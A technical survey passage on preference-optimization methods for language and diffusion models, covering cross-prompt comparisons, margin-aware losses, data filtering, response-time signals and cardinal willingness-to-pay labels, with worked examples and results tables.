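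Adding more rejected answers may also help little. *Relative Preference Optimization* compares each chosen answer with more rejected ones but adds no better chosen answers. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, and once they differ enough from the rejected ones, making the rejected ones worse has limited returns.

### The extension to images

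Several of the same researchers adapted the method to models that generate images from text. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They applied the loss to single steps, since the probability of a finished image is too expensive to compute. To measure similarity, they used CLIP, a network that represents texts and images in the same space, so the weights depend on the images as well as the prompts. They also moved the weight outside the logarithm because this worked better:

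$$-\,\omega_{ij}\log\sigma\big(h_{w,i} - h_{l,j}\big)$$

A low weight now shrinks the push without changing $\beta$, and the push fades as the model learns the comparison.

The gains over Diffusion-DPO, the corresponding version of DPO, were small on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The score from HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, was 27.37, compared with 27.23 for Diffusion-DPO and 27.88 for fine-tuning on only the preferred images. On the larger SDXL model, the score rose from 28.08 with Diffusion-DPO to 28.66, while fine-tuning on only the preferred images made the model worse. Gu and colleagues trained their own models but downloaded the Diffusion-DPO ones, so differences in training may account for part of either gain.

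They also trained models to imitate a visual style. The preferred image in each pair was a copy edited to look like, for example, a Van Gogh painting, and the rejected image was the unedited original. The table shows how the temperature affected both tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID measures how far the generated images are from the preferred ones, so lower is better.

| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
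|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, HPS | 27.373 | 27.286 | 27.245 | 27.176 | 27.205 |
| Van Gogh style, FID | 31.96 | 16.26 | 13.66 | 13.82 | 13.25 |

On human preferences, HPS was highest at $\tau = 0.01$. At this temperature, a loser only 0.05 farther away than another gets less than 1% of the other's weight, so most of the weight usually goes to a single loser, typically the winner's own. As the weights became more even, the HPS advantage over Diffusion-DPO (27.233) almost disappeared. Other reward models gave less regular results, and two of the five gave their highest scores at a temperature of 1 or 2.

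In the style task, nearly uniform weights worked best, and cross-prompt comparisons clearly helped. Every preferred image has the style and every rejected image lacks it, so pairing any winner with any loser gives a correct label, whatever their prompts. This supports using cross-prompt comparisons when one shared property decides all the labels, which is rarely true of chatbot answers.

### Comparing winners and losers by rank

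*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses unlabelled cross-prompt comparisons but assumes only that winners as a group are better than losers as a group, not that every winner beats every loser. Its method, AOT, has a version for unpaired data that sorts the winners in a batch by their current log-probability ratios, sorts the losers the same way, and compares the two lists rank by rank.

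In the dinner example, the winners' scores are 0.5 and 3 and the losers' are −0.5 and 2.5. RPO compares the dish name (0.5) with the rejected recipe (2.5). AOT compares 0.5 with −0.5 and 3 with 2.5, and both comparisons are correct. More generally, if every winner in a batch of complete records scores higher than its own loser, then after sorting, each winner also scores higher than the loser at the same rank. Prompt offsets don't change this, since they shift the scores of both answers in a record equally. But AOT sorts by the model's own scores, so it can still produce false comparisons while those scores are wrong.

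Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. The unpaired version of AOT won 31.3% of comparisons, DPO 27.4% and KTO 24.9%. On six other benchmarks, AOT and DPO scored about the same. The researchers used $\beta = 0.01$ because higher values generally lowered performance. That finding makes it more likely that a lower effective $\beta$ contributed to RPO's gains, although their main comparison didn't include RPO.

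Other researchers also seem to have left RPO out of their comparisons. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists AlpacaEval 2 scores for nine earlier methods, including DPO, KTO and IPO but not RPO. For images, neither *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) nor *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) includes Diffusion-RPO as a baseline. These omissions leave the reported gains without independent confirmation, though they don't show that the method fails. The stronger results for cross-prompt comparisons by Sun, Shen and Ton don't confirm those gains either, because they labeled each pair with a reward model instead of assuming that the earlier winner was better.

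## Using differences in preference strength between pairs

RPO and AOT compare answers across prompts. Other methods compare only answers to the same prompt and use differences in how strongly annotators hold their preferences.

Suppose two records have true margins of 0.2 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 55% of annotators would choose the better answer in the first record and 95% in the second. A single label per record doesn't show this difference, as with the dinner records.

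When the model predicts a margin of 0 for both records, the standard loss on each is 0.69, and the gradient pushes both margins up with a strength of 0.5. Once the model predicts the true margins, the losses fall to 0.60 and 0.05, and the gradient strengths to 0.45 and 0.05. Training then pushes more than nine times as hard on the weaker preference. If many annotators had judged that pair, the labels from the 45% who chose the other answer would cancel this push. With a single label, the margin can keep growing, and there is a 45% chance that the label is wrong.

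### Soft targets from quality ratings

An early remedy was to ask for a larger margin where raters saw a larger difference. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the reward models for Llama 2 and UltraRM subtract a term for the rated strength $m$ inside the loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \alpha m\big)$$

This gives strong preferences a harder push, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows, even on the weakest record.

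Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), changed the target instead. They turn the rated difference into a probability $p$ and train the model to predict it:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m), \qquad L = -\,p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the margin the model predicts, from a reward model's scores or DPO's log-probability ratios, and $\gamma$ converts rating points into reward. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when $d = \gamma m$. Each record therefore has its own finite stopping point. The table shows the upward push on the two example records, with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and ratings equal to the true margins:

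| Loss | Model's predicted margin | Push, weak preference (0.2) | Push, strong preference (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard | true margin | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Margin term | 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Margin term | true margin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMPO | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| MMPO | true margin | 0 | 0 |

MMPO's loss doesn't compare records with each other, unlike MAPL's, which orders their margins. But MMPO uses the same $\gamma$ for all records, so it treats a three-point rating difference as an equally strong preference whether the prompt is about a recipe or a tax form. If a judge rates every answer to one prompt two points too high, the error cancels when the ratings are subtracted, but if the judge uses a narrower range of scores on some prompts, preferences there look weaker than they are.

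Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and on SHP, a set of Reddit replies with users' votes. They compared it with DPO on MT-Bench, which also uses a 10-point scale:

| Preference data | Base model | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 7B | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
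| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | not reported | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| SHP | Gemma 2B | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| SHP | Gemma 7B | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains with GPT-4's ratings are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the gains with votes are much larger. With votes, ordinary DPO left the 7B model worse than before training. One would expect this if many of the vote-based labels are nearly random.

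Conservative DPO, which softens all targets by the same amount, scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback with Gemma 7B, below ordinary DPO's 7.40. MMPO's advantage therefore probably comes from the differences between records. MMPO also halved the 7B model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10.

For best-of-N sampling, MMPO helped only when there were many candidates. With Gemma 2B, the ordinary reward model led to a slightly higher MT-Bench score with 16 candidates (5.15 against 5.07), and the MMPO reward model led to a higher score with 256 (5.28 against 5.16). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that MMPO's reward models have fewer errors that a search over many candidates can exploit, but differences of about 0.1 are weak evidence.

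### Dropping unclear pairs

A simpler option is to train only on clear preferences. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, select them without any ratings. They keep a record if DPO's reference model gives the two answers sufficiently different probabilities per token:

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

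The length of an answer in tokens is $|y|$. With $\delta = 1$, the average token in one answer has to be about 2.7 times as probable as in the other. It doesn't matter which answer the reference model favours. Diwan and colleagues found that pairs with larger gaps tended to have GPT-4 scores that were further apart, so the size of the gap can indicate a difference in quality even when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

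Kim and colleagues filtered records by rated difference as a comparison for MMPO. All scores below are for DPO on MT-Bench, and brackets show the share of the data kept.

| Data and model | Filter | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | reference-model gap | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%), 6.97 (48%), 6.99 (21%) |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | reference-model gap | 7.40 | 7.77 (57%), 7.80 (31%) |
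| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | reference-model gap | 7.74 | 7.88 (57%), 7.85 (48%) |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma 7B | GPT-4 score difference | 7.40 | 6.93 (94%), 7.03 (58%), 7.07 (35%) |
| SHP, Gemma 7B | difference in votes | 6.49 | 6.76 (83%), 7.04 (74%), 7.08 (57%) |

Mistral's gain of 0.17 came from the best of three thresholds, and the other two made almost no difference. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every model. All seven filtered runs did at least as well as training on the full data, but a run on a random 70% of the records would show whether the choice of records matters. Either way, a developer can save computation, since Mistral did no worse with a fifth of the data.

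On the same dataset, filtering by GPT-4's scores lowered performance. The first step removed only the 6% of pairs that GPT-4 had scored equally. Their labels can't have contained much information about quality, yet the score fell by 0.47, more than any gain from the reference-model filter. Differences between training runs may be large enough to explain most of the changes in the UltraFeedback scores. The SHP scores, by contrast, rise at every step.

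### Mixing margins within a batch

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduces Reward Margin Optimization, which combines filtering with two other changes. The filter first removes records that the model has in the wrong order and gets even more wrong after training on the full dataset. It also drops many records whose margins stay small. (The printed formula for this second step keeps small margins and drops large ones. This is probably a misprint, because it would discard most of the data, and the reported filter removes only 6%.) One of the other changes is an extra loss term that pushes up margins below the median.

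In the third change, Ru and colleagues arrange the batches so that each contains a wide spread of margins. They sort all records by margin and assign them to the batches in turn, so with 500 batches, the first gets records 1, 501, 1,001 and so on. They then swap random records between batches whenever this raises the total variance within batches.

The variance of the margins across the whole dataset is the average variance within batches plus the variance of the batch averages. This total is fixed, so raising the first part lowers the second, and the procedure gives all batches nearly the same average margin. The possible gain is small because random assignment to batches of 16 already achieves about 94% of the possible variance within batches, leaving room for an increase of about 7%. The measured increases were between 7.0% and 8.1%.

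DPO's loss still treats each record in a batch separately, so the arrangement only changes which records share an update. The ablation tests this arrangement on about 8,000 records from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The figures are the trained model's length-corrected win rates against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
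|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random batches | 54.0 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| DPO, mixed batches | 56.4 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 |
| Other two changes, random batches | 57.8 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| All three changes | 59.8 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

Mixing the batches added an average of 3.1 points to ordinary DPO and 1.9 points to the rest of RMO. Batches of records with similar margins did worse than random batches for all four models. A raw win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but mixed batches scored higher in all eight. This is good evidence that mixing has a small benefit, and it takes almost no extra work.

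It is less clear that the benefit comes from preference strength. Ru and colleagues arrange the batches by a margin equal to the difference between the two answers' total log-probabilities under the model, with no correction for length. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so this margin depends heavily on which answer is longer. Mixed batches may mainly balance records where the longer answer was preferred with records where the shorter one was. Arranging the batches by the difference in length alone would test this.

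### When the largest gap gives worse data

Training on pairs with a larger difference in quality can produce a worse model, even though the preferences are clearer. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a model write many answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train the model on the highest-scored answer against the lowest-scored one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five answers per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Increasing the number of answers beyond 20 made the chosen answers better and the difference larger, but the trained model got worse.

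They then took 200 answers per prompt, always used the best one as the chosen answer, and varied which one to reject. The positions are relative to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores, and the gaps assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Rejected answer | Expected gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 5.5σ | 43.1 |
| μ − 2σ | 4.7σ | 48.1 |
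| μ − σ | 3.7σ | 47.8 |
| μ | 2.7σ | 47.7 |
| μ + σ | 1.7σ | 38.1 |
| μ + 2σ | 0.7σ | 25.9 |

Training on pairs with very small gaps barely raised the model's win rate from its initial 23.8%. Gaps between 2.7σ and 4.7σ gave similar results. Using the very worst answer as the rejected one lowered the win rate by five points, or by seven with 400 answers per prompt.

The score gap can't explain the drop in win rate. Pairing an answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest-scored answer gave a win rate of 42.6%, while pairing the highest-scored answer with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave 48.1%, although the expected gap is the same. When the rejected answer stayed at $\mu - 2\sigma$, choosing the answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ instead of the highest-scored one made almost no difference (48.2% against 48.1%), so the drop must come from rejecting the lowest-scored answer.

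Xiao and colleagues explain that the lowest of hundreds of scores belongs to an outlier, perhaps an answer that breaks off or repeats itself. The model almost never produces such an answer, so learning to avoid it does little for ordinary answers. They add that the loss saturates, so a pair with a large reward gap leaves the model almost nothing to learn. DPO's loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, however, so the gap can have this effect only indirectly, because the model soon learns to tell such different answers apart. Training loss was indeed lowest for the pairs with the largest gaps.

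The proposed remedy is to use the worst of five random answers as the rejected response and the best of as many answers as resources allow as the chosen response. Performance then rose with the number of answers, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 answers.

### What reconciles the findings

The label may be wrong when two answers are close in quality, and it is right but adds little information when the rejected answer is an outlier. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the most informative pairs were neither very close nor very far apart in quality.

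Whether to drop weak pairs then depends on how noisy their labels are. In SHP, a few votes can decide which reply counts as preferred, and both filtering and soft targets helped. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 applies the same criteria to every answer, so even a one-point difference may be informative, and dropping such pairs loses data. MMPO keeps weak pairs but limits how much the model learns from each, which is safer if the ratings are good. MMPO would do little about outliers, because a rated difference of nine points gives a target close to the standard label of 1.

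The studies also measure different things under the name of margin. An explicit margin is a difference in quality according to a rater or reward model. An implicit margin is the difference in DPO's own rewards, which shows what the language model has learnt so far. As *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) points out, earlier work had found it useful to select records with large explicit margins and records with small implicit ones, and the two rules can disagree about the same record. The paper combines them into an "alignment potential":

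$$M_{\mathrm{AP}} = \big|\text{explicit margin}\big| - \big|\text{implicit margin}\big|$$

Before training, the two example records have potentials of 0.2 and 3. If training raises both implicit margins to 3, the potentials fall to −2.8 and 0, so neither record needs further training, and the one with the weaker preference has already had too much. Because the potential uses absolute values, it can be low even when the model ranks the answers wrongly. If the explicit margin is 3 and the implicit margin is −3, the potential is 0, although the model has the most to learn from this record.

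Implicit margins and margins from an external reward model are not interchangeable. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two, with some records strongly positive on one and strongly negative on the other. Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model agreed closely, so they aren't random, but two related models can share the same bias. The paper's selection method gives low priority to any record with a low margin from even one source.

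### Ratings and comparisons of strength

Ratings are the most common source of strength estimates, and they contain some information about how firmly people hold a preference. In the repeated judgments described earlier, people confirmed 74% of their stronger preferences and 59% of their slight ones. But *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) points out that raters who agree on the better answer may still give it different scores. A common unit, such as willingness to pay, would give the scores a shared meaning.

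An AI judge scores all answers on one scale, but its biases affect the margins. When there is no judge, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the margin from the similarity between the two answers, reasoning that near-identical answers can't differ much in quality. In UltraFeedback, similarity fell as the difference in GPT-4's scores grew, but with so much scatter that similarity is a poor guide to the margin in any single record.

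Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. This is a margin comparison with a label of its own. If $m_s$ is the model's margin on the stronger record and $m_w$ its margin on the weaker one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m_s - \mathrm{sg}[m_w]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats $m_w$ as a constant. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit $m_w$ to a fixed range, because the loss can explode without this.

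The method pushes a record only when it is the stronger of the two. With randomly drawn pairs, it also works as a gradual filter, because it pushes stronger records more often, from never for the weakest to every comparison for the strongest. In a second version, every record appears equally often as the stronger one. With Llama-3.2-3B, this version predicted held-out preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, and it also beat DPO with the true score differences as margins. It gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Random pairs gave lower accuracy but margins closer to the true ones, and Chittepu and colleagues recommend them when the quality of the model's answers matters most.

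The labels in this experiment came from the score differences in UltraFeedback, so they were always consistent with one scale, whereas human answers to the same question might not be.

### Response times and mouse movements

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a decision as a random walk that starts at zero and ends when it reaches $b$ or $-b$, one boundary for each option. The walk drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ proportional to the difference in value. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a margin of $2bv$. The average decision time is $\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$.

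For the two example records, this predicts that if the weak preference takes ten seconds on average, the strong one takes six. Individual times for the weak preference have a standard deviation of about eight seconds, so a single time is a poor measure of strength. Real times also include reading, which can take much longer than deciding when the answer is long, and some annotators are faster than others.

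*ResponseRank* deals with part of this by comparing times only within groups, such as the records of one annotator. It ranks each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary record with a margin of 0 at the end. The model then learns margins that make this ranking likely. For our two records, the probability of the ranking "strong, weak, zero" is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0.2}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+1} = 0.90 \times 0.55 = 0.50$$

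and with the first two swapped it is only 0.05. A group with a single record gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so records without a time can stay in the dataset. On synthetic data, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the records, and shuffling the times removed the advantage. The times were simulated, though, and the experiment on language data used agreement between annotators as the measure of strength instead.

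Response times can also correct a problem that collecting more choices can't. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A with a margin of 1 and 30% prefer B with a margin of 4. A wins 52% of the choices, although the average margin favours B by 0.5. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average margin, even if annotators are anonymous and each judges only one pair. The proof assumes that all annotators follow the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious.

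Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. The estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of the individual participants' preferences, compared with about 0.994 when estimated from choices alone. The gain was consistent but small, and the task involved almost no reading. They note that the usual preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

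Mouse movements may reveal more than a single time measurement. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse data greatly improved reward models' predictions on 695 pairs of answers, where a prompted Claude model was right only 53% of the time. The researchers then used the reward model's confidence to measure preference strength, which the workers' yes-or-no labels lacked, and gave clear preferences more weight in training.

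## Weighing improvements on one prompt against another

The methods described so far use preference strength to learn more from noisy labels. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give another reason to measure it. Training changes parameters that all prompts share, so an update that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another. A developer then has to know which improvement matters more.

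In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. The correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, so A is the better model. But binary labels record one win for A and two for B, and these labels would be the same if the correction were worth only 0.1.

We can work out what DPO does with these three labels. Suppose the only models available are mixtures that give A's answers with probability $\theta$ and B's otherwise, and training starts at $\theta = 0.5$. With $t = \beta\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, the loss is

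$$-\log\sigma(t) - 2\log\sigma(-t)$$

The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(t) = 1/3$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means $\theta \approx 0.001$, so the trained model almost always gives B's answers and keeps the medical error. In this setting, DPO favours whichever model wins on more prompts.

### Identical labels from different priorities

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from binary same-prompt labels. They assume that the developer can rank any two models, and that this ranking is transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if A is better than B, mixing both with a third model in the same proportion doesn't change their order. Under these conditions, the developer ranks models by a sum of expected rewards:

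$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The labels are free of errors, and there can be any number of them.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A is better on the first prompt and model B is better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their labels are therefore identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

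In the proof, the algorithm can choose between only two models. This restriction represents the limits on real training, where the model has finitely many parameters and has to stay close to the reference model.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that same-prompt data are enough to train a policy, because that argument took the margins as known. Whitfill and Slocum also show that two rewards rank all models the same way if and only if $r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $a$ is positive and the same for all prompts. The prompt offsets $c(x)$ still don't matter, but the margins have to be on a common scale. Binary labels therefore lack a comparison of margins across prompts, not a judgment between answers to different prompts.

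A single margin comparison is enough to choose between two improvements. Weighing one improvement against two others, as in the medical example, requires knowing their sizes. *ResponseRank* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of margins determine the reward up to a linear transformation. Collecting many margin comparisons could therefore provide those sizes.

To see whether real training makes such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation records during DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the records had a higher loss than at the start. Limited capacity is only one possible cause, since the loss on a mislabeled record should rise as the model improves.

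### How much the wrong choice can cost

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) estimate how much worse the chosen model can be. They describe a pretrained language model as a fixed set of $m$ skills, called circuits, each of which can answer any query. Further training only decides which circuit answers which query. The model maps each query to an internal representation and chooses a circuit, or a random mix of circuits, for each representation. There are far more queries than representations, so the model can't pick the best circuit for every query. They again assume ideal labels, with unlimited, error-free comparisons between the answers of any two circuits.

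In their simplest example, the model can't tell three queries apart and has to use one circuit for all of them. These values fit the example:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

According to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, standard RLHF here amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF picks A even though C is worth more in total. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, the rankings would be the same and A would be the right choice.

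The general theorem covers every pretrained model of this kind and every algorithm. For each there is some set of values under which the best model that training could have reached is better than the chosen one by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{m}$. The proof constructs these values as follows:

1. Split the queries into $\sqrt{m}$ groups that the model can't tell apart. A random split shows that this is possible, because each representation then tends to get a similar number of queries from every group.
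2. Give each group a different favourite circuit, and have all queries rank the remaining circuits in the same order. The algorithm sees these rankings and produces a model.
3. For each representation, find a group whose favourite the model uses with probability at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. One must exist, since the probabilities of $\sqrt{m}$ different circuits can't add up to more than 1.
4. For queries in that group, make the favourite worth almost 1 and the other circuits almost 0. For all other queries, make every circuit worth about $1/m$. These values agree with the rankings from step 2.

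With 100 circuits there are ten groups. If we ignore the approximation errors, the trained model's average value is at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$. Using the neglected favourite for each representation would give $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, almost six times as much. This is a worst case, with values chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, so it doesn't measure what developers lose in practice.

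Zhao and colleagues suggest that this problem occurs in real reasoning models. Backtracking to check a step is often unnecessary but sometimes corrects an answer, so it resembles circuit C. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as an annotator, choose between two correct answers to the same problem, only one of which backtracked. Given the shortest answer of each kind and standard labeling instructions, it chose the one without backtracking in 72% of cases on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and in 56% on LiveBench. But using only correct answers leaves out the cases where backtracking would have prevented a mistake. The results show that the annotator preferred answers without unnecessary checking, and comparisons between unfiltered answers might differ.

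### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for their willingness to pay. An annotator ranks two answers to a prompt and enters the most they would spend to get the better one. Dollar amounts can be compared proportionally, while an answer rated 5 needn't be five times as good as one rated 1. For some of the data, annotators instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

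Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They said that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing. One annotator valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 more than the text "#NAME?". A more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than the alternative.

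The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar results. They divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which assumes that the improvements matter about equally to everyone. Agreement was about 67% on a small set that several annotators judged. Each training record has an amount from only one person.

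Their training method, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), fits the difference between DPO's log-probability ratios to the amount $w$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) - w\big)^2$$

This gives each record its own stopping point, as did the soft targets that Kim and colleagues used. In the medical example, CDPO's loss is lowest at $t = (100 - 0.2 - 0.2)/3 = 33.2$, so the model almost always gives A's answers. For such mixtures, CDPO favours the model whose improvements have the higher total value.

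#### Choosing between two models

Whitfill and Slocum tested this situation with annotators, using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. The numbers add up to more than 48 because both methods count as right when the annotator likes the two models equally, which suggests 12 such ties. Without them, CDPO would lead by 32 to 4. This is strong evidence that the amounts help when the methods disagree, but in the other 88% of cases the amounts didn't change which model the method favoured. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated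 the result.

#### Training on real and simulated amounts

In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact margin between answers for CDPO, but only the sign of that margin for DPO. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO on new answers, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The margins had no noise, however, so the result shows what CDPO could achieve with perfect measurements of preference strength.

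With the human amounts, the gains were smaller. The table gives the percentage of held-out records on which the trained Mistral-7B model favoured the preferred answer:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All records equal | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
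| Differences in style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO got about as many records right as DPO but did better on the important ones. The style figures match 6/9 and 5/9, so they may come from very few records. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%.

Worryingly, both methods' accuracy was close to chance when all records counted equally, and it depended heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO was right on 65% of the records and DPO on 50%, while at 0.25 both were right on only 34%. CDPO was ahead on the weighted measures at all three values of $\beta$, but its lead of three or four points is small compared with these changes in accuracy. The human data therefore support the direction of the effect more than its size.

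### If the policy can treat each prompt separately

One reply to both theorems is that a sufficiently flexible model faces no trade-off. It can correct the medical error and improve the style elsewhere, and learning to do both requires only information about which answer to each prompt is best. *ResponseRank* makes a similar point about tasks without uncertainty, where the best policy depends only on the order of outcomes.

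The full version of the theorem by Zhao and colleagues allows for this. Apart from constants, the factor by which the chosen model can fall short is the smaller of $\sqrt{m}$ and

$$\frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi| + |Z|)} + |Z|}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of queries, $|Z|$ the number of representations and $|\Phi|$ the number of ways the model could learn to map one to the other. Take a million queries and 100 circuits. If $|Z|$ and $\log|\Phi|$ are both 1,000, the second expression is about 22, so the bound is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If both are 100,000, it falls to 1.8, and with a representation for every query the guaranteed loss disappears. Nobody knows which of these values describes a real language model.

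But even a perfectly flexible model has to make trade-offs between prompts if it must stay close to the reference model. Suppose the good answer to each of two prompts starts with a probability of 1%. Raising it to 50% adds 1.61 to the KL divergence on either prompt. If the limit on KL divergence allows only one such change, choosing the better one requires knowing how much the reward improves on each prompt, which the order of the answers doesn't show. If the good answer's reward is higher by 10, the change adds $0.49 \times 10 = 4.9$ to the expected reward, but if it is higher by only 0.5, the change adds about 0.25.

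Flexibility also doesn't help when people with different needs type the same prompt. The model has to give them the same answer, or the same mix of answers, so training it means weighing a large benefit to some users against a small benefit to others.

### Reading the size of a difference from disagreement

Both theorems about exact labels leave out the information in annotators' disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this disagreement reveals the margins. With enough labels, a developer could recover all the margins on one scale and make the right trade-offs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier positive results about RLHF rely on this.

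It works only if the noise has the same scale on every prompt. Let $q(x)$ be the noise scale for prompt $x$. The probability of choosing the better answer is then

$$\Pr(\text{better answer chosen}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A larger $q(x)$ makes choices more random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling $q(x)$ lowers annotators' accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. A standard reward model assumes $q(x) = 1$ throughout, so it would estimate a margin half as large.

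With invented values, the error can hide a large difference or even reverse the order:

| Improvement | True margin | Noise scale | Choose the better answer | Margin inferred at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling error corrected | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Obvious medical error corrected | 10 | 2 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Clearer wording | 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 2 |
| Subtle medical error corrected | 6 | 4 | 81.8% | 1.5 |

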